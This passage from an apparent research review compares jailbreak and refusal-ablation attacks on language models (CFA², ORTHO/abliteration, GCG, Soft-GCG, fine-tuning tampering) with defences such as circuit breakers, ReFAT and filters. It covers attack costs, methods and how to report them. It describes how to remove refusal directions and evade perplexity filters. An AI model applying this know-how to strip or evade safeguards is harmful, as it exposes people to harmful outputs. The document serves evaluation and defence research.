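The table omits ORTHO, the closest competitor to CFA². Like CFA², ORTHO edits the weights once and then lets the model answer normally, so it should take the same 2.4 seconds. *WRDO* (2026), which tries to improve the refusal direction by weighting the training prompts differently, describes ORTHO as a one-shot edit with no overhead when the model runs. The speed advantage over GCG therefore comes from using a fixed weight edit and isn't a reason to prefer CFA² to ORTHO.

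### When the calibration pays for itself

CFA² needs successful jailbreaks of 100 requests before it can find its direction. Suppose that an attacker gets them from 100 GCG runs, all successful, at 340 seconds each. That takes 34,000 seconds, or 9.4 hours. Each later prompt saves $340 - 2.4 = 337.6$ seconds, so the attacker recovers the cost after

$$N^\star = \frac{34{,}000}{337.6} \approx 101 \text{ further prompts}.$$

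At the 32.5% success rate that Zhou and colleagues list for GCG on Llama 2 7B, an attacker needs about 308 runs to get 100 successes. Those runs take 29 hours, and the attacker makes up that time after about 311 prompts.

These assumptions are illustrative, since Zhou and colleagues don't report how long their calibration took. They paired each request with every variant that had worked, which could mean more runs than this. At the 15.7% GCG success rate they list for Llama 3.1 8B, 100 successes would take about 639 runs, more than the number of requests in HarmBench. An attacker could also reuse published jailbreaks with almost no computation, if they work on the target model.

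The break-even point depends surprisingly little on how fast GCG is. If the calibration takes $K$ runs of $t$ seconds each, and the edited model answers in $g$ seconds, then

$$N^\star = \frac{Kt}{t - g},$$

which is close to $K$ whenever the search takes much longer than the answer. With Mazeika and colleagues' 20 minutes per run, the 308 runs would take 103 hours instead of 29, but the break-even point would still be about 309 prompts. So the number of runs is the most useful thing to know about the calibration.

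This calculation counts the GCG runs entirely as calibration overhead. If the attacker wanted answers to those 100 requests anyway, the successful runs have already provided them, and part of that overhead disappears. The same applies to a researcher who has to run GCG as a baseline, although reusing its successes for calibration creates the overlap with the test set discussed earlier.

CFA² also needs a sparse autoencoder for the target model. Zhou and colleagues downloaded ready-made autoencoders for all four of their models. If none existed for the target model, the attacker would have to train one, and the break-even calculation doesn't include that training. The autoencoder they used for Mistral 7B had been trained on 100 million tokens of text.

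### ORTHO needs no jailbreaks to start with

An attacker can calculate ORTHO's direction from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, without any successful jailbreaks. Most of the computation goes to testing candidate directions. For a model with 112 candidates, the published recipe uses 256 forward passes (runs of the model over a text) to record the activations, then 96 passes per candidate to compute the three selection scores. The total is about 11,000 passes, compared with 256,000 evaluations in a full GCG search for one suffix. By this count, finding ORTHO's direction takes about 4% of the computation needed to attack one request with GCG.

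Finding a refusal direction may require even fewer prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* recomputes a refusal direction 100 times, each time from a random set of only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The recomputed directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference direction, where 1 means an identical direction. This is good evidence that the direction is stable, but it doesn't show that an attack using the smaller sets would succeed as often.

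Zhang and Sun describe DBDI, which needs two directions, as data-efficient. With the simplified chat template, 10 pairs of prompts gave a success rate of 94.2% on AdvBench, close to the 97.9% from 100 pairs. With the official template, using 10 pairs instead of 100 lowered the rate by 11 points, from 96.0% to 84.9%.

### Tuning can cost more than finding the direction

Zhang and Sun report that preparing DBDI, which includes extracting the vectors and training the classifiers, takes 15 to 25 seconds per layer. For the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, that is 8 to 13 minutes. The intervention itself adds almost nothing to the time per answer because it is a few vector operations at one layer.

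The 15 to 25 seconds don't appear to include the grid search for DBDI's two strengths. If a researcher tested 100 settings on 50 prompts each, at 2.4 seconds per answer, the search would take about 3.3 hours, at least 15 times as long as the rest of the preparation. Running many prompts at once would shorten the search, and a coarser grid might be enough, since Zhang and Sun found a large region of settings that worked well. Even so, a paper should include tuning in the one-off preparation time.

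An internal intervention can also require a lot of computation for every prompt. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such attack, HMNS. For each request, HMNS switches off attention heads (parallel units inside the attention part of each layer) one at a time and measures how much the model's next-token prediction changes. It then switches off the most influential heads and adds a random vector in a direction that they can't write to. If the attempt fails, HMNS repeats the whole process.

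On AdvBench, HMNS needs an average of 2.0 queries per request to Llama 2 7B, against 12.8 for AutoDAN. But the query count excludes the forward passes used to test every attention head, which number about a thousand per attempt because the model has 1,024 heads. Pramanik and colleagues point out that existing evaluation protocols ignore the computation that internal interventions require. They convert this work into "forward-equivalent passes" and compare HMNS with repeated sampling on the same computing budget. By their accounting, HMNS is still level or ahead on both computation and waiting time.

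### Counting passes through the model

Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes through the model that they needed to develop each of their attacks. A backward pass computes gradients. Pass counts are easier to compare than running times because they don't depend on the hardware.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
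| PAIR, adapted to write one suffix for all prompts | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Latent attack | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, each kind | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Che and colleagues conclude that tampering attacks tend to be more efficient than attacks on the input. That holds in comparison with GCG, but BEAST, a prompt attack that builds its suffix without gradients, needed about half as many passes in total as the embedding and latent attacks. All the attacks in the table are universal, so these passes are needed only once, not for each prompt. ORTHO isn't in the table, but its roughly 11,000 passes would fall within GCG's range. This suggests that its huge compute advantage over prompt-specific GCG mostly disappears against a short universal search.

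The GCG search in this table was short. It used 512 forward passes per backward pass, the same as one round of the original attack, so Che and colleagues ran 10 to 50 rounds, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues ran. A full search would have taken at least ten times as much computation and might have succeeded more often.

Che and colleagues also warn that the same number of passes can involve different amounts of arithmetic, because the texts differ in length. A forward pass over $n$ tokens in a model with $P$ parameters takes roughly $2Pn$ operations. One of their fine-tuning attacks makes a single step on 64 examples of up to 512 tokens each, or up to 32,768 tokens in total. A pass over one 60-token prompt processes less than 1/500 of that maximum, yet each counts as one forward pass. Reporting the number of tokens processed would solve this problem. The fine-tuning row also understates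 some runs, since their list of settings includes attacks with 25 and 50 steps.

### Embedding attacks against discrete search

Schwinn and colleagues report that their embedding attack needs only nine iterations on average to make a model begin with the target opening, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable discrete attacks. The claim is plausible if speed is measured in model runs. Nine iterations take 18 passes (nine forward and nine backward), and GCG's full budget of 256,000 evaluations is about 14,000 times as many. But this comparison assumes that GCG uses its full budget, and Schwinn and colleagues don't give matched running times. Producing the opening is also easier than producing a useful answer.

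Schwinn and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning is better controlled, because they ran both attacks on the same model and requests. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 iterations. A universal embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory. They scored both attacks with a keyword rule.

### A faster prompt attack changes the comparison

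Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replace GCG's trial swaps with a gradual search called Soft-GCG. Instead of one token, each position in the suffix holds a score $\phi_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The attack turns the scores into weights and gives the model a weighted average of the token embeddings $E_v$:

$$w_v = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\phi_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}, \qquad e = \sum_v w_v E_v.$$

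Here $g_v$ is random noise that helps the search avoid getting stuck, and $\tau$ is a temperature. As in an embedding attack, gradient descent can improve all the positions at once. The attack then lowers the temperature until each position settles on one token. Ignoring the noise, if "cat" has a score of 2 and "dog" has a score of 0, "cat" gets a weight of 73% at a temperature of 2 and almost 100% at 0.1. At the end, the attack keeps the highest-scoring token at each position, so the result is ordinary text.

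On the same hardware, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes to produce a suffix for Llama 2 7B and GCG took 81 minutes, which Cakar and colleagues report as a 33-fold speedup. *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported a 43-fold speedup from a run of just under two minutes. Cakar and colleagues attribute the higher figure to shorter runs of 500 steps, and prefer 2,000 steps because the results were more consistent. Loading the model takes up most of the 2.5 minutes, so the search itself must have sped up by more than 33 times.

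If the same speedup applied to the prompt-specific search in the CFA² table, GCG's time would fall from 340 seconds to about 10, and CFA²'s advantage would shrink from 142-fold to about fourfold. Cakar and colleagues didn't test this, since they produced one shared suffix per configuration, but the estimate shows how much a slow prompt baseline can exaggerate the speed advantage of an internal method. Like Soft-GCG, *Attention Eclipse* (2025) also speeds up GCG. It adds a loss based on the model's attention, which raises GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 67.9% to 91.2% in less than a third of the time.

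A serious weakness of the Soft-GCG result is that Cakar and colleagues judged success by keywords. In another experiment in the same paper, they ran ordinary GCG for 200 rounds and scored the answers in several ways. Judged by keywords, GCG succeeded 76% of the time and directional ablation 98%. Judged by HarmBench's classifier, the rates were 0% and 62%. A suffix that scores well on keywords may therefore produce nothing harmful, and nobody has shown that Soft-GCG reaches useful answers 33 times as fast. GCG's 0% is partly due to the short run, since 200 rounds is less than half the original number.

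### What to report

An attack's total computing time should include its failed runs. Fu and colleagues got higher success rates from SM by raising its iteration limit, but a higher limit also makes every failed search take longer. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests after 100 seconds each and runs for 1,000 seconds on each of the other 20. The failures use 71% of the computing time, and including them raises the average time per success from 100 seconds to 350.

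The fairest single figure is the cost per successful answer. If an attack succeeds at a rate $p$, this is

$$\frac{F + Nc}{Np} = \frac{F}{Np} + \frac{c}{p}.$$

Measuring time per success instead of time per prompt can reverse a ranking. In the CFA² table, PAIR takes about a ninth as long as SM per prompt, but its listed success rate on Llama 2 7B is 9.3%, compared with 92.1% for SM. PAIR therefore takes 484 seconds per success, while SM takes 438 and GCG takes 1,046. These figures are rough because the times and the success rates may come from different runs.

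The time CFA² takes per success depends on how many requests the attacker has. With the 29-hour calibration above, it is about 267 seconds over 400 requests and about 13 seconds over 10,000. Readers can't see this difference if a paper gives only the 2.4 seconds, so it should report $F$ and $c$ separately and let readers put in their own $N$.

A paper should report the number of forward and backward passes, the tokens processed, the hardware and the running time. It should count every tuning trial, every failed run and any jailbreaks used for calibration, including those someone else produced. The prompt baseline should be a fast, current version, run for enough rounds that its success rate levels off. Otherwise the comparison may only show that the researchers stopped a prompt attack such as GCG too early.

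## Testing robustness to defences, settings and models

Zhou and colleagues call CFA² a robust attack in their title, but their experiments measure how often it succeeds, how fast it runs and whether it transfers, not whether it gets past a defence. Papers use "robust" for at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning of "robust" | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The attack survives defences | Run it against filters and against models trained to resist it |
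| It works on new requests | Keep the test requests out of calibration |
| It works on other models | Apply the finished suffix or edit without refitting it |
| It survives small changes of set-up | Vary the system prompt, chat template and calibration prompts |

An attack can easily be robust to defences but not to a change of model, or the reverse. A prompt filter detects nothing unusual when an attacker uses ORTHO, but the same edit is useless on a model with different weights. GCG's suffixes sometimes work on models the attacker has never seen, but they are so unusual that a simple filter can catch them.

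### Filters on the prompt and the answer

An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. The simplest kind for this purpose rejects text with high perplexity. If a 10-token request has a perplexity of 20 and GCG adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 794, and the filter blocks it. An internal intervention doesn't change the prompt, so the perplexity stays at 20.

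This advantage disappears if the filter looks at what the user is asking for. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), keyword rules take little compute but are easy to evade by paraphrasing, while trained classifiers work better but are slower and can themselves be attacked. Those weaknesses help an attacker who rewrites the prompt, but someone using an internal intervention sends the harmful request in plain words, which is the easiest case for a content filter.

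A content filter could reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose an internal attack gets compliance on 80% of requests and a prompt attack on 50%. If a classifier blocks 90% of the internal attack's plain requests but only 40% of the prompt attack's disguised ones, and blocking is unrelated to whether the attack would have worked, the success rates become 8% for the internal attack and 30% for the prompt attack.

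Output filters check the model's answer, so they can catch a harmful one whether the attacker manipulated the prompt or the activations.

Filters constrain an attacker only when someone else runs the system, since a person who has downloaded a model can leave them out. For an internal intervention, they matter mainly when a company unknowingly deploys a model that somebody else has edited. Researchers who compare attacks with filters switched on should state that they are assuming this situation.

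Kadali and Papalexakis also built a defence that works inside the model. They recorded activations for jailbreak and harmless prompts, reduced them to a few underlying patterns, and trained a classifier on each layer's patterns. For each new prompt, the defence skips the layers where the signs of a jailbreak are strongest. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety behaviour already removed, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't hide the defence's effect. It blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

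Even with the 94% result, if 10 of every 1,000 prompts are jailbreaks, the defence stops about 8 of them and disrupts about 59 harmless prompts. It also runs alongside the model, so an attacker who controls the machine can switch it off like any other filter.

### Training the model to resist

A developer who publishes weights can't rely on anything outside them, which is why several defences try to change the model itself.

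Circuit breakers, also known as representation routing, retrain the model so that harmful content no longer produces the hidden states it used to. For a new hidden state $h$ and the original model's state $h_0$ on the same text, the training loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big)_{\text{harmful}} + b\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the balance. On harmful text, the loss pushes the new state to a right angle with the old one, as when $(3, 4)$ becomes $(4, -3)$. On harmless text, it keeps the state where it was. The model should then be unable to continue a harmful answer coherently even if it has started one. In principle this could survive the removal of a refusal direction, because it doesn't depend on the model deciding to refuse.

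Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the hidden states during training and teaches the model to answer safely anyway. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on a safe answer and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(h + \delta;\, \theta).$$

The inner step searches for the most damaging disturbance $\delta$ up to size $\varepsilon$, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it.

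ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), replaces that search with the disturbance that ORTHO's users would choose. It removes the refusal direction from the hidden state during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. In the earlier toy example, the model has to refuse when its hidden state is $(0, 0, 2)$ instead of the usual $(3, 4, 2)$.

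Under refusal ablation, Llama 3 8B hardened in this way still opens its answers in a compliant tone, but then refuses politely or explains why the request is harmful. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases, or only at the first few words, could easily count those answers as successful attacks. Some GCG prompts still jailbreak the hardened model. The ReFAT paper suggests that these prompts put the model in a linguistic context very unlike the harmless Alpaca instructions used to compute the refusal direction, and proposes computing it from more varied instructions.

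### Hiding the refusal direction

Several defences from the second half of 2026 target abliteration, the usual name among open-source developers for editing refusal out of a model's weights. These defences try to make the refusal direction hard to find, rather than teaching the model to refuse without it.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes a defence that edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write random substitutes for the refusal signal, then corrects the matrices that read from the stream so that the model behaves as before. Presumably the substitutes differ from one another, because an attacker using a difference in means could find a single shared substitute as easily as the original signal. On Llama 3 8B, the defence raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than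 half a point. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the refusal score by 14.70 points but did more damage to general ability. Gemma's rate of harmful outputs also stayed close to that of the undefended model, so many of the extra refusals may have replaced answers that weren't harmful.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also edits finished weights, adding decoy parameters optimised on a small set of prompts. This needs no retraining and doesn't slow the model down. A second edit then projects out a direction linked to unnecessary refusals, the same operation as ORTHO but used here for defence.

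*INSEP* (2026) trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts no longer differ much along the difference-in-means direction. The model still has to tell them apart, and a toy example shows that it can. Suppose that harmful prompts produce the hidden states $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and harmless prompts produce $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both averages are $(0, 0)$, so there is no difference in means to remove. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one, and a later layer could learn to use it. This protects only against attackers who rely on averages. An attacker who found the first coordinate another way could delete it, and the model could no longer tell the prompts apart.

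The choice of attack matters a great deal when testing defences against abliteration. According to *INSEP*, every earlier defence had been tested against at most one form of abliteration. *INSEP* tests seven defences against five attacks, four of them forms of abliteration, on eight models. A fair test should also recompute the refusal direction on the defended model and search all the candidate directions again, since an attacker would do the same. Reusing the undefended model's direction would make almost any change to the weights look protective.

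*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tests whether newer models resist ORTHO better even without such defences. It compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are "not uniformly" more resistant. A researcher therefore can't assume that a refusal-ablation result from one generation of models holds for the next, in either direction.

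### What TamperBench tested

The broadest test of hardened models is *TamperBench*, which applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and include five versions of Llama 3 8B, each hardened with a different defence: circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT, CRL or TAR. CRL extends circuit breakers by clustering the hidden states of harmful prompts, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training.

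For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings. The benchmark discarded every setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value, then reported the remaining setting with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without this limit, the top-scoring attack could be one that badly damaged the model's capabilities. For example, the version of Qwen3 8B rated most harmful without the limit had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

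All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The list of attacks shows that this result almost entirely reflects fine-tuning.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives tuning | Fine-tunes on harmful answers with a jailbreak framing added | 0.84 |
| Full harmful fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on harmful answers | 0.82 |
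| Harmful LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights instead | 0.81 |
| Backdoor tuning | Fine-tunes with a trigger phrase added | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Fine-tunes on harmful answers in French | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation tuning | Fine-tunes with a change of framing added | 0.76 |
| Harmless fine-tuning (two kinds) | Trains on ordinary book text | Lower, but above the untouched model |
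| Embedding attack | Optimises 20 input vectors, leaving the weights alone | Fairly mild on models with 7–8 billion parameters |

The worst-case score over nine attacks is high if any one of them works. Eight of the nine are fine-tuning attacks, and competing-objectives tuning alone gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. So the headline result would be much the same if the embedding attack had failed every time.

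The embedding attack is the only one in the set that doesn't change the model's weights, and it was tested less thoroughly than the others. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so it used one published configuration instead of 40 trials. Its mild results therefore don't show that embedding attacks are weaker than fine-tuning. None of the nine attacks removes a refusal direction, so ReFAT's poor results show that training against ablation doesn't protect a model from fine-tuning, but not that ReFAT fails against ORTHO.

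Against malicious fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B hardened with CRL had an average score of 0.85, the same as the undefended model. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, however, CRL cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 5%. CRL was designed to resist attacks on prompts and embeddings, so neither result is surprising, but a paper that reported only one would give a misleading idea of the defence.

TAR limited the damage most, lowering Llama 3 8B's worst-case score by 0.12. But it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 0.24. The 10% limit doesn't capture this drop because it is measured from the hardened model's score. The size of TAR's benefit also depends on the judge. With StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41 across malicious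 attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

The benchmark's developers also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, and found them largely ineffective. Against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, no defence in that experiment, tuned or untuned, brought the score below 0.82. A paper's choice of attack budget can therefore make the same defence look excellent or useless, just as it can make a baseline attack look strong or weak.

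Larger models were not more robust either. In smaller searches with harmful LoRA, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

### New requests and small changes of set-up

Chang and colleagues provide better evidence on new requests than Zhou and colleagues, who recalibrated CFA² for their second benchmark. Chang and colleagues tested ordinary refusal ablation and removed 143 of their 720 harmful calibration instructions that overlapped with the test prompts. The directions they found with the rest also worked on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, where ablation raised the average share of non-refusals from 49% to 96%. The starting figure is probably too high because their judge often mistook refusals for compliance on such prompts, but the increase is large.

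Refusal ablation also seems stable when only the random sampling of answers changes. Chang and colleagues ran the same attack twice on two of the models they tested, because two selection rules had picked the same direction. The share of non-refusals differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points between runs.

ORTHO is less stable when the researcher changes its inputs. The system prompt can change its success rate by more than 50 points, as the Llama 2 results showed, and the choice of layer and token position also matters. The harmless calibration prompts may matter just as much. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study by Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones gave no working refusal direction. DBDI relies on closely matched prompts for one of its directions, so the effect of matching deserves a direct test.

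Dang and Ngo offer a way to detect problems with last-layer ablation before generating any text. They use stored hidden states to calculate the share of harmful prompts on which the edit would change the model's most likely first token. If the share is low, plain ablation will probably be too weak, and their correction should help. They developed the analysis on three models, then used this share and the overlap between the refusal direction and the average harmless state to record predictions of how five more models would behave. They were right about four of the five.

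### Sending an attack to another model

An attacker can send a suffix to a closed model but can't edit its activations. With open models, an attacker can try to reuse one model's refusal direction on another, which Chang and colleagues tested.

They ablated each of the twelve related models described earlier using a direction from another of the three pretraining runs. They measured the effect as

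$$T = \frac{v_{\text{other}} - v_{\text{none}}}{v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{none}}},$$

where $v$ is the share of plainly harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, with the other run's direction removed, with no edit, or with the model's own direction removed. A value of 1 means that the borrowed direction works as well as the model's own. The values lay between −0.018 and 0.025, so borrowed directions did essentially nothing.

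The likely reason is that each run arranges its activation space differently. Suppose that one model represents refusal along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0, 1)$. Removing the first model's direction from the second leaves refusal untouched, but a quarter turn would line the two up. Chang and colleagues looked for such a rotation by running both models on the same instructions and solving

$$\min_Q \sum_i \lVert Q a_i - b_i \rVert^2, \qquad Q^\top Q = I,$$

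where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' activations at the same token. After rotation, the borrowed direction had an average $T$ of 0.90, and it met the researchers' standard for success in 11 of the 12 models. A rotation fitted on mismatched prompts averaged only 0.04. One weakness is that about half of the tokens used to fit the rotation were chat-template tokens that every prompt shares, and without them the rotation lined up the directions poorly for the models where the researchers checked this.

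None of this helps against a closed model, because finding the rotation requires activations from both models. An attacker who has those could calculate the second model's refusal direction directly. When models shared a pretraining run, a direction from one worked on another without rotation, with an average $T$ of 1.01, even though the models had seen their safety training examples in a different order. An edit may therefore carry over between such models, but researchers should check each case.

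CFA²'s black-box experiment appears to contradict this, since Zhou and colleagues report success on two models whose internals they never touched. They didn't transfer the edit, however. This was the prompt-selection version of CFA², which uses Llama 2 7B to rank the 20 rewrites of each request by

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \cos\big(s(x_i),\, s(x)\big) - \lambda\, u(x_i).$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the features related to the task, $u$ is the total activity of the features related to refusal, $x$ is the original request and $x_i$ is a rewritten version of it. The target models were Llama 2 13B and 70B.

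| What the target model received | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The original request | 6.8% |
| A random rewrite from the 20 | 22.5% |
| A GCG suffix found on Llama 2 7B | 28.2% |
| An AutoDAN prompt found on Llama 2 7B | 41.4% |
| The rewrite that did best on Llama 2 7B | 44.2% |
| The rewrite chosen by CFA²'s features | 54.9% |

The 54.9% is for chosen rewrites and the 28.2% is for GCG's gibberish suffixes, but a random rewrite already gets most of the way to GCG's score. The more informative comparison is with the rewrite that did best on the smaller model, because both selection methods draw on the same 20 candidates. CFA²'s features add about 11 points over that rewrite, which is decent evidence that they are useful for choosing prompts, at least within one family of models. Nobody edited the larger models' weights, so the result doesn't show whether projecting the direction out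 of them would work.

### Models that were trained alike

A prompt attack that should in principle transfer between models may work on one model and fail on a nearly identical one. Chang and colleagues measured this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, varying only the random seed between the three, then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They collected 20 answers from each of the final models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked on which models.

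Because 20 answers give only a rough success rate for each prompt, even two identical models wouldn't agree perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation $r$ by the models' reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, which measure how well each model's results agree with themselves:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}.$$

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
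|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Changing the random seed made far more difference than changing the data. Repeating a run with its original seed didn't restore the agreement either. Two repeats of one run gave an average correlation of 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in graphics processors' arithmetic are enough to change the course of training.

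The ranking of attacks can change between training runs on the same data. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one on a given model was also the best on a model from a different run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when both models came from the same run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the order flipped on a model from a different run about a quarter of the time. The margins of error discussed earlier don't include this variation, because they cover only the choice of requests. A 10- to 20-point lead on Llama 2 7B may therefore be specific to that set of weights.

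The small models and fixed templates limit how far these results generalise. GCG could search for a new suffix on each model, so it might be more consistent than the templates. Human labels on four of the models confirmed that sharing a run matters, but the effect was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the automatic judge.

Refusal ablation was more consistent, working on all twelve models in the earlier experiment once the researchers had recalibrated it for each one. Only the procedure for finding the edit carries over between models, and this is nearly always what researchers mean when they claim an internal attack "generalises across models".

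### Side effects of ordinary steering

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can also change its resistance to jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, such as sycophancy or openness, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between paired answers that did and didn't show it. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations at various strengths and gave the model JailbreakBench's harmful requests, alone or with one of two simple jailbreak templates.

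Without a template, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points, but steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised it from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple template raised it to 80%. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, which is plausible because it makes a model more agreeable. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made attacks less successful, which is harder to explain from the meaning of the trait.

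With one of the templates, the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five models, but only 2% in Qwen 2.5 3B. The relationship was steepest in the largest models, which the paper interprets as greater sensitivity. Some of the steepness may come from the size of the vectors, since the same nominal strength can mean a larger change in a model with larger activations.

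The 2026 paper found that removing the refusal component from a steering vector made it safer. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much weaker results when they tried this across more attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which suggests that overlap is not the whole explanation. Their own method, CAST, learns the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes to the steering effect and new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate for each model, followed by the worst case.

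| Model | No steering | Steered | Refusal direction removed from the vector | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5%, 43.5% | 35.0%, 63.5% | 33.6%, 61.4% | 15.7%, 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0%, 20.6% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 7.5%, 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5%, 4.7% | 12.5%, 51.2% | 10.8%, 51.4% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction did not change the worst case, so the vectors must also weaken refusal in some other way. CAST nearly undoes the damage on Llama, and on Qwen 2.5 7B it makes the steered model harder to jailbreak than the original. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. However, CAST's objective rewards refusals beyond the original level, so the Qwen result may instead reflect a corrected vector that pushes the model towards refusal.

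When comparing attacks, a steered model should be treated as a different target from the unsteered one. An operator who adds a steering vector for tone or personality should therefore rerun the safety tests with that vector in place, and a paper that reports an attack's success should state whether any steering was active during the test.

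## What an internal result says about prompt attacks

An attack on a model's activations requires access to its weights, but most people can reach a model only through its prompt. The developer of a closed model may still want to run internal attacks because they might show that the model is vulnerable to prompts nobody has found yet.

### Why more freedom doesn't give an upper bound

There is a simple argument that they should. Suppose that some suffix makes a model comply with a request. An attacker who controls the activations can run the model on the request with the suffix and record the final hidden state behind each token of the answer. Writing those states into a run on the request alone produces the same answer, because the next-token probabilities depend only on that state. So for anything that text can do, some intervention can do it too. If $J$ is an attack's success on a given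 request, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all prompts and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all interventions, then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} J(a) \;\ge\; \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} J(s).$$

If the best possible intervention fails, every prompt fails as well.

The inequality is true but not very useful, because an attacker who can set the final hidden state to any value can make a model output almost anything, including answers it doesn't know. The left-hand side is therefore close to 1 for every model. To learn something about the model, a tester has to restrict the intervention, for example to a small change or to one vector for all requests. But the restricted set may no longer contain the change that the suffix would have made, so the inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold.

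ORTHO is a single choice $a_0$ from $\mathcal{A}$. We know only that $J(a_0) \le \max_a J(a)$, so $J(a_0)$ could be above or below the value for the best prompt. For example, suppose that a toy model refuses whenever the two numbers in its hidden state add up to more than 2, and that a request produces $(3, 4)$. Ablating the first coordinate gives $(0, 4)$, and the model still refuses, but a suffix that moves the state to $(1, 0.5)$ succeeds.

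With the default system prompt, GCG beat ORTHO on all three Llama 2 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. On the two larger models, universal GCG, which uses the same suffix for every request, also did slightly better than ORTHO, so tailoring the suffix to each request can't be the only reason for GCG's advantage.

A successful intervention also does not guarantee that a successful prompt exists. Prompts can produce only some of the hidden states that an attacker could set directly, and the state that ablation creates may not be among them. Whether internal attacks predict prompt attacks therefore has to be tested.

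### Models with unlearned knowledge

Che and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. These methods try to remove hazardous biology knowledge while leaving other abilities intact. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge.

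Five of the study's eleven attacks changed the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The other six were the tampering attacks described earlier. The prompt attacks represented attacks that an evaluator hasn't foreseen.

The table compares the tampering attacks with the prompt attacks. The correlations and the shares beaten come from the company OwnYourAI's summary of the paper.

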